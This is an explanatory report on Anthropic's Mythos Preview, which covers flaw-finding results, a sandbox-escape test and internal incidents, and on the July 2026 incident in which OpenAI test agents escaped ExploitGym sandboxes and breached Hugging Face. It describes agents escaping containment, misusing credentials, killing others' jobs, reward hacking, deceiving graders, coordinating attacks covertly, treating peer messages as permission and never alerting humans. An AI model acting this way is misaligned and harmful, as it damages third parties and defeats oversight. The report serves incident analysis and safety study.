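Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public, although its formal safety policy did not require this. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that only a handpicked group of technology and security companies would get access until Anthropic had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into complete attacks.

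Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let partners that maintain important software use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in it before attackers had a comparable model. Automated monitors checked for signs of misuse but did not block requests, because defenders may also need an exploit to confirm that a flaw is dangerous. Epoch AI puts the value of the free use Anthropic offered at up to $100 million.

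Anthropic reported that by late May, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for a large share of the web, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. These partners know their own software well, but they received the model free, and Epoch AI advises against treating them as completely neutral.

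Anthropic has since widened access. In June it released a successor, Mythos 5, to selected organisations and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the general public. In October it merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

### Better at finding flaws, or searching harder?

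In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's claims, assessing the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. That estimate is quite uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some of the comparisons that had rated the two models equal used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

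The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing paid for an enormous amount of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claims some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this weakens Anthropic's claim but doesn't refute it.

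The code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because other AI tools had already searched it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) went further and called the common belief that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models "just not true."

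Anthropic's own tests suggest that Mythos Preview is better than the company's Opus models at finding flaws, though the improvement is much smaller than in exploitation. In an experiment with 7,000 entry points, where each model had one run per entry point, Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6. On a similar private Anthropic benchmark, cited by Epoch AI, it caused a crash 76.7% of the time, against 61.5% for the later Opus 4.8. Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter, both of which save the people who check the reports a lot of time.

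### Few fixes so far

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. In November, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's ledger, a public list of flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers.

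Anthropic's dashboard for the same date, 2 November, shows 629 fixes out of 5,087 reported flaws. VulnCheck's total is nearly the same, so the two counts evidently cover mostly the same reports but differ on how many flaws were fixed. VulnCheck's count puts the share at about 4%, compared with about 12% on the dashboard. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches, which may explain part of the gap. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the dashboard's figure includes any fix that arrives after the company sent its report, whether or not the report prompted it. Both counts include flaws that other Claude models found, so neither measures Mythos Preview alone.

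Anthropic had told maintainers about only about one in seven of the 37,966 findings, and most of the rest were waiting for a person to check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure, but maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Many of the entries in the ledger had appeared only since early September, so some maintainers may also have had little time to respond.

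Still, the shortage of fixes is a serious problem for a project meant to protect software before attackers catch up. As early as May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at their request. Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that rate can't be applied to reports they never saw. Of 34 such reports that curl had published by November, its maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

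VulnCheck is also sceptical about the danger. It traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those catalogued in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is reassuring about the flaws Anthropic has disclosed, but it is weak evidence of what attackers could do with a model like Mythos Preview, since they would look for other flaws and would not report them.

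### The sandbox test

Anthropic also tested whether the model could break out of a sandbox. The System Card describes an experiment with an earlier version that employees were already using. A simulated user told the model, which was working on a secured computer, to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model escaped, and the researcher learned of this from an unexpected email.

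The model had been told to escape and send a message. Without being asked, it also posted details of its exploit on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. Anthropic describes this as an effort to demonstrate its success. The model also obtained broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few chosen services. Anthropic lists this among the "additional, more concerning actions", but the instructions arguably covered at least part of it, since the model needed some way out to deliver the message.

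The model escaped its sandbox but did not reach Anthropic's internal systems during the test. The sandbox was separate from the computers that ran the model and stored its weights. Outside testers found that an early version was very good at escaping sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during employees' everyday use of the model, outside any planned test. Nearly all involved earlier versions. Some versions searched for credentials and used them to reach services that the company had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked the model to stop one job on a shared server, it shut down every similar job, including other people's, despite a warning to be careful. Anthropic had reviewed the model for 24 hours before letting employees use it widely,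 but the review missed the worst of this behaviour, which was rare and tended to appear in long sessions.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. The company changed the training and reports no equally severe incidents with the version it gave to partners, but it urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could do lasting harm.

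## What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and says the company did not know which model powered them. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own.

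Both companies later published detailed accounts. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), appeared on 27 July, and OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. The same day, METR published a review of the agents' behaviour by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline and METR took the technical details of the break-in from the two companies. However, the link between OpenAI's agents and the break-in is well supported. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

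### The one permitted opening

The ExploitGym sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches software packages from public catalogues and keeps copies of them. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own research network. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory downloaded it from the internet.

This kept the agents off the internet only as long as Artifactory fetched nothing but packages. An agent that could make it fetch something else would have an indirect internet connection. Artifactory also served many runs at once, and OpenAI had given these runs the same credential. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation could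 therefore see traces of each other there.

### Notes in the package service

The misuse of Artifactory began in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it required files in Google Drive, which the agent could not open without internet access. The agent attacked Artifactory to get the files and failed, but it did write a file to the service. On 12 May, a different agent was missing a protein database file and reasoned that another agent might have it. According to OpenAI's technical report, it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

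From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. The shared credential already let them write files, so they did not need to exploit a flaw.

On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to make it fetch internet pages of their choice. The same day, agents with limited web access in a separate piece of research found six Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left publicly exposed. They used these to create a repository on the platform and a small relay program for reaching other websites. OpenAI's agents were therefore using strangers' credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before the July break-in, though OpenAI has found no evidence that the two are connected. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but their significance was not clear to the leaders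 who handled the next incident.

OpenAI started training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model also had access to Artifactory and could read what earlier models had left there. It later did most of the work in the attack on Hugging Face.

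On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test found a zero-day in Artifactory that let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They created administrator accounts and installed add-ons to run commands inside the service. They used the service so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI's staff found the unauthorised changes the next day, took the service offline and rebuilt it. They blocked the route the agents had used and removed the shared credential from new runs. The rebuild also erased the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and that cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

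### Internet access and a new message board

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are in UTC), about three hours after the earliest runs that METR examined had started, one agent reached a public bug-tracking page through Artifactory. The agents had found another previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt service, separate from the one OpenAI had just closed.

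The agents also restored communication that day, this time by writing messages in folder names. Late in the evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas, which started the incident's main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

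An agent normally finishes its run without passing anything on to the others. Here, when one agent posted a credential or a working technique on the board, it became available to all of them, including agents that OpenAI launched later. The agents divided up the work, and several acted as coordinators. One coordinator gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. The agents also adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting each other's work.

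This did not always work. In a message that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that another's programs were blocking its own and that requests to pause them had gone unanswered. A few agents read the board and declined to take part.

METR's figures for the board are estimates. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR also traced a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and established that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The count of agents is therefore more reliable than the descriptions of which agents led others.

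On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls stopped the second agent from connecting to the internet directly, but it got around them through Artifactory.

The agents also gained control of a computer outside OpenAI that day. While searching for ExploitGym solutions, one of them found an application that anyone on the internet could reach. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using it to run the related CyberGym test. The agents took full control of the container the application ran in. They found no useful solutions there, but they could now run programs and send requests to other websites much more freely than through Artifactory. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face calling this machine the "launchpad" for the whole campaign. For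 storage, the agents used an account on another outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, after finding the account's credentials in a public archive of leaked text.

### Exposed credentials

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the platform. It confirmed that they could be used to publish material there, then posted them on the message board. The credentials gave the agents the same rights as ordinary users and no access to the company's internal systems.

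The agents spent much of the day trying to get further by ordinary means. They tried to open new accounts, apparently without success, and asked for access to restricted datasets, some of which they received. Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as coming from bots.

### Code running on Hugging Face's servers

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets, partly so that visitors can preview them. The programs that do this, called workers, run on production servers, which support the live platform. Anyone who can publish a dataset can therefore make a worker open a file of their choice, and the exposed credentials gave the agents this ability.

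At 04:38 on 11 July, a malicious dataset caused a worker to reveal private information from the server it was running on, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The dataset exploited a file-disclosure flaw, which let the agents read data but not run anything. They posted the credentials on the message board less than half an hour later. About a fifth of the agents active on the board were working on Hugging Face before this discovery, and more than 90% eventually joined in.

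At 16:07, agents ran their own command on a worker for the first time, using a code-injection flaw, in which a program executes data as instructions. OpenAI describes both this flaw and the earlier one as zero-days. The agents had taken about eleven and a half hours to go from reading a worker's data to controlling a worker.

Later that day, an agent wrote a small program that the agents could install on one worker after another. Every few seconds, the program checked a dataset on Hugging Face's public site for new commands, ran them and sent the results back through the same dataset. Attackers use this kind of channel, known as command and control, to send instructions to compromised machines. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

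### From one worker to several clusters

Each worker runs in its own container, which limits what an agent can do by controlling one. On the evening of 11 July, an agent used a compromised worker's access rights to take full control of the machine it ran on. OpenAI says this happened on at least one production machine. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a software company's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, gives the number as 11 and adds that the agents read a single store holding 136 production keys. The two counts are compatible, and Hugging Face was better able to examine its own machines.

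Hugging Face manages its machines in groups called clusters. Around midnight, an agent used a stolen credential to list about 54 destinations connected to the company's access system. It also gained administrator-level but read-only access to one cluster. Early on 12 July, agents started programs in two other connected clusters, and at least one of these programs had access to everything on the machine it ran on. The agents could now change parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure as well as view it.

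OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, though their access differed between clusters. That time excludes the days they spent finding a way in.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents still had the credentials and tools the group had collected.

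On the afternoon of 12 July, agents gathered more credentials from workers in four cloud regions. These included credentials for Hugging Face's production database, internal messaging system and code store, and dozens of keys for other companies' services. That night, the agents used a stolen key to connect the machine at Modal to Hugging Face's private network. Soon after midnight on 13 July, they downloaded four private code repositories.

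Agents also used a stolen key to alter a private code repository and propose the change for inclusion, which triggered an automatic process that ran their code. The change never entered the main version of the software or reached a release. Hugging Face shut the agents out later that day, and the last action its investigators recovered was at 14:14.

### About 17,600 actions, and several different durations

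Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. It used logs the agents had left on the machine at Modal and compared them with its own records. The agents may have done more, because the total covers only the actions investigators could recover. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day.

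| Date | Reconstructed actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up outside OpenAI |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's servers and clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Moving through the internal network and code store |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The total is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* cites an outside assessment that they often repeated actions, returned to finished tasks and issued many incoherent commands. A few successful steps caused the damage, although the agents may have needed many failed attempts to find them.

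Published accounts differ on how long the attack lasted, from a weekend to five days, mostly because they use different starting points. In its first notice, Hugging Face said that the intruder moved through its clusters "over a weekend", and 11 and 12 July were a Saturday and Sunday. In its later timeline, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company said the intruder spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure. This fits the period from the first disclosure of a worker's data early on 11 July to the last recovered action on 13 July.

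The 17,600 actions cover a longer period, about four and a half days, because Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing outside its systems. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts five days by starting on 8 July, when the agents regained internet access. None of these figures includes the misuse of Artifactory in May and June, or what the agents did inside OpenAI after Hugging Face shut them out.

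### Two models with unequal roles

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 700 agents were involved, so about 35 would have run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The research model is the "highly persistent" one whose training began in June. It is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI trained it to keep working on difficult tasks and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. Its agents set up the main message board and carried out the main chain of steps, from the first malicious dataset to the private code. OpenAI's first notice called the model "pre-release", but a week later the company clarified that it had never intended to release it.

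OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, with more safeguards than it had in this test. One of the model's agents repeated the code-injection attack on a different Hugging Face worker and obtained temporary credentials. When it tried to use them to see more of the cluster, Hugging Face's access controls blocked it. Another agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing models. Others tried exposed user credentials and posted on the board.

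GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model, therefore took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it would be misleading to say that it led the attack. Its agents could draw on discoveries that the research model's agents had shared. It is unclear from the incident whether GPT-5.6 Sol's agents would have got as far without those discoveries.

### Inside OpenAI's own systems

Some of the agents also attacked the research network running their tests. OpenAI treats this as separate activity that did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, although the agents used Artifactory and the account at Organization 1 for both.

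On 9 July, an agent began trying to replace a trusted component of the CyberGym test with its own version, so that the target it had to attack would load it. It got the replacement into Artifactory's store, but OpenAI found no sign that any computer used it. On 13 July, agents exploited another zero-day in Artifactory, stole its credential-signing key and made themselves administrators again.

The most serious intrusion into OpenAI's network came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. Starting from Artifactory, agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to take over its host machine, then gained administrator access to a whole research cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of the test infrastructure to the internet.

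On the same day, agents in a different test run found key material that the earlier activity had left in Artifactory, a shared service, and used it to make themselves administrators. They did not have to repeat the original break-in. These agents used a third model, another unreleased one from OpenAI. It belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI's report calls its next model, but had different final training. It had no known part in the attack on Hugging Face.

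OpenAI reports that none of this affected its customers' data or the working of its products.

### What the agents reached and what they did not

The only customer content the agents opened at Hugging Face was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read some technical records of users' search queries. Hugging Face found no effect on any other public models, datasets, applications or software packages. It reported on 16 July that the software it distributes was clean, so people who downloaded it did not receive anything the agents had changed.

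The agents copied Hugging Face's private source code and held working credentials for most of the systems behind its platform. They moved some of the private data they took through public Hugging Face repositories, including a CyberGym archive that they had encrypted and split into parts. They also downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account.

A Hugging Face engineer who helped write the timeline told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. Mexico Business News reports that Hugging Face still had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

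The number of other organisations involved depends on what counts as a breach. Modal's customer lost control of the container running its application, but Modal states that its own platform was not compromised. At Organization 1, the agents used one customer's account for storage, and OpenAI has found no evidence of a wider effect on that service.

In July, OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that its agents had entered with publicly exposed credentials during the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. The account at Organization 1 fits the description of the storage account, and the application at Modal resembles the relay, though OpenAI does not explicitly say so. The agents had entered a few more accounts during other tests. They also used public tools, such as sites for sharing text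 or taking screenshots of web pages, without breaking into any accounts on them.

JFrog was affected because its product Artifactory, which its customers relied on, had several unknown flaws. OpenAI reported these flaws to JFrog after its agents had exploited some of them. Willison points out that the release notes for a corrected version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. The researchers who maintain ExploitGym did not help run OpenAI's test, and the agents could get the benchmark's published paper and code without breaking into the researchers' systems.

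## Why OpenAI's agents left their assigned task

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the usual instructions for ExploitGym rule it out. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes the prompt's requirement that the final exploit make real use of the assigned flaw. According to METR, OpenAI's agents had this rule too, discussed it at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. Misunderstanding the task therefore doesn't explain what they did.

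OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the agents leaving their task: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. METR and Redwood Research found much the same patterns in their joint investigation, but they disagree with OpenAI about what most of the agents were trying to achieve.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Developers train agents partly by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a grader (usually a program) scores the result, and training makes the behavior that led to a high score more likely. The grader can reward only what it checks. About ten years ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, because the targets earned points.

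ExploitGym treats the flag as proof that an agent exploited the assigned flaw, but an agent that gets the flag another way hasn't shown that skill. METR reports that OpenAI's agents took about four hours to develop a shortcut that gave them the correct flag for any task in the benchmark.

The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But some had read ExploitGym's published paper and code, which describe a second check on whether the agent used the assigned flaw. They spent days trying to pass this check because they assumed that OpenAI ran it too. OpenAI did not, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. Some agents also tried to mislead the automatic grader, though METR rarely found them trying to deceive people.

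### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Some of these tasks may just be very hard, but others are probably impossible, because some flaws can only crash a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible even with the standard defences off. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its grader accepted a correct flag no matter how the agent got it, so a task could count as solved even if its assigned flaw could not be used to get the flag.

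The agent that started the main message board had one of these tasks. The flaw it was assigned affected only data that the program then threw away, so exploiting it could not reveal the flag. METR points out that an agent stuck on a hacking task will often look for other versions of the software or for published attacks on it. In OpenAI's sandbox, that search led agents to Artifactory, where they could see traces of one another.

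A hopeless task was not enough by itself to make an agent join the board. If OpenAI spread the tens of thousands of agents it launched evenly over the tasks, more than 4,000 of them had one of the 198 hopeless ones, but only about 1,200 agents ever took part in the board.

The agents that did take part tended to have more time to work. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and found that its agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. To measure their full capability, it let some of them use far more reasoning than its customers can buy. Agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to find and use the board. A longer run gives an agent more chances to find a way out, and OpenAI found that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on.

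The effects of difficulty and persistence are hard to separate because an agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task may use up its whole budget. OpenAI's figures show that both were associated with joining the board, but not how much each contributed.

OpenAI also says that the agents lacked a "safe exit", an acceptable way to stop when a task could not be done. Having one seemed to help in Matter's experiment with missing software components, but that experiment was small and harmless, so it is only weak evidence of what a safe exit would have done in July.

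### What training had rewarded

This kind of test measures a model without changing it, so the agents would have gained nothing from a high score. OpenAI looked for the cause of their behaviour in earlier training, using AI monitors to review the reasoning and actions in millions of runs.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw in this setup, used it to access the hidden copy, and submitted that copy as its own work, receiving a high reward. It had wondered whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

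In another task, unrelated to hacking or copying software, the agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had far more permissions than it needed, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. OpenAI cites this as one of the cases where training rewarded a model for going outside the intended setup.

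OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says it can't ensure that every problem is solvable as intended, given the scale of its training. It also doesn't want to punish every shortcut, since users often want an agent to find unexpected efficiencies.

During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that were out of bounds. The overall rate of unauthorised contact between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes the agents carried this habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off.

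This is good evidence that the behaviour grew during training, and the two examples show how rewards could have encouraged it. It is weaker evidence of how much the rewards contributed to the July attack. The chart of rising probing covers only part of one training run, and OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison model trained without the faulty rewards. OpenAI says only that training with those rewards "may have contributed". The research model accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, but that figure means little without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

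### What the message board changed

OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. If that means at least 20,000, then at most 6% of them, or about 1,200, reached the main board. About 700 of those joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when it began. Reaching the board therefore seems to have made a large difference to whether an agent joined, although the agents that reached it were already looking for a way around their tasks.

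METR sorted the agents' messages by type and counted about 37,000 that shared information or ideas and 19,000 that asked questions or made requests. Fewer than 4,000 coordinated work, for example by assigning it or telling other agents to wait. An agent that had run out of ideas could now learn a method that another agent had already tested.

The board also let projects continue after the agents that started them had stopped. The board's founder sent a file of notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, and handed over the research. The new agent became one of the board's main coordinators.

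Many agents worked for the group with no benefit to their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs early, because the results might help the others. Recruiters for these experiments looked for agents with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its task was already lost and that the result would save hundreds. The first agent decided to go ahead, but METR did not confirm that it did. METR saw no agents trying to benefit from the board while leaving the group's work to others.

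Agents also treated messages from one another as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything.

### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

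METR searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood what they were doing, and found that they often did. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment.

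Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and the changes were usually narrow. One agent held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. A third agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. The third agent used the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, built the first malicious dataset and helped break into the company's servers.

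Some agents refused to join the attack, but none tried to warn a human. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered warning anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw nobody to report to and did not look for a way to reach anyone.

### Solutions, or information about the grader?

OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR concludes that most of them wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could get their shortcut past it. Before seeing the evidence, METR investigator Cotra had expected a theft of answer keys (*the hugging face attack surprised me*, 2026).

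METR based its conclusion on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8:00 and 9:00 on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. AI assistants read the transcripts and marked every reason each agent gave, so most agents appear in several rows of the table.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
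| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The assistants also picked one main reason why each agent left its assigned task. The reason was the grader for about 60% of agents, and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%.

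The two accounts are closer than they first appear. In a blog post published on the same day as its technical report, OpenAI said that most agents already had the correct flag but carried on because they believed it was not enough. Such an agent might still look for a real solution, because an exploit that used the assigned flaw would have passed the check it expected. Records of earlier attempts could serve either aim, by showing how another agent had solved the task or how the grader had judged the attempt. The search for Hugging Face credentials began when an agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, the related benchmark.

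METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and it did not check the assistants' labels in detail. Some agents had no clear plan. The first agent to run commands on a Hugging Face server had reasoned vaguely that hidden logs from earlier agents might contain something new.

METR's account fits the order of events better. The agents had a shortcut to every flag by 9 July, two days before they got into Hugging Face's servers, so a search for flags cannot explain the attack. Developers could remove one reason for such attacks by keeping solutions off the internet, but agents trying to understand their grader might still break into any system that could hold information about it.

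### The limits of the outside investigation

METR and Redwood originally had two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more data each time. During the first two visits, their transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity in the attack. They received a nearly complete set on the third visit and had two days to study it.

That is why GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the counts of motives depend heavily on its judgement. It made errors and tended to take the agents' side. The investigators also had to consider that it might deceive them, since agents running on the same model had cooperated in the attack. They did not catch it lying but are not confident that they would have noticed. METR warns that the selected examples may make the agents' reasoning and teamwork look better than they were.

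OpenAI also chose the dates of the investigation, which officially covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. Those dates excluded the message boards of May and early June and the intrusion into OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July. How the behaviour arose in training was also out of scope, so METR did not check OpenAI's explanation of it.

The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers. They could only read what the agents had written at the time, so they could not test whether the behaviour would stop if the model were given only solvable tasks or if the message board were removed. This is the most serious limit on any claim about causes.

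OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report and let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text.

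### How rare was it?

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that led other agents away from their goals. The company's own records give reason to doubt at least part of this explanation.

None of the three conditions was unusual at OpenAI. More than a fifth of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by its models, and the ExploitGym paper had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and teamwork.

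The behaviour began on 20 April, eleven weeks before the July break-out, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to Artifactory. The first agents to misuse the service in May had ordinary training tasks, so the misuse did not require a hacking test. By 17 June, agents were exchanging messages on a second copy of Artifactory. After the July rebuild, new agents set up another message board within a day of the tests restarting. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

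On 27 June, a security tool also alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and reach other systems, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

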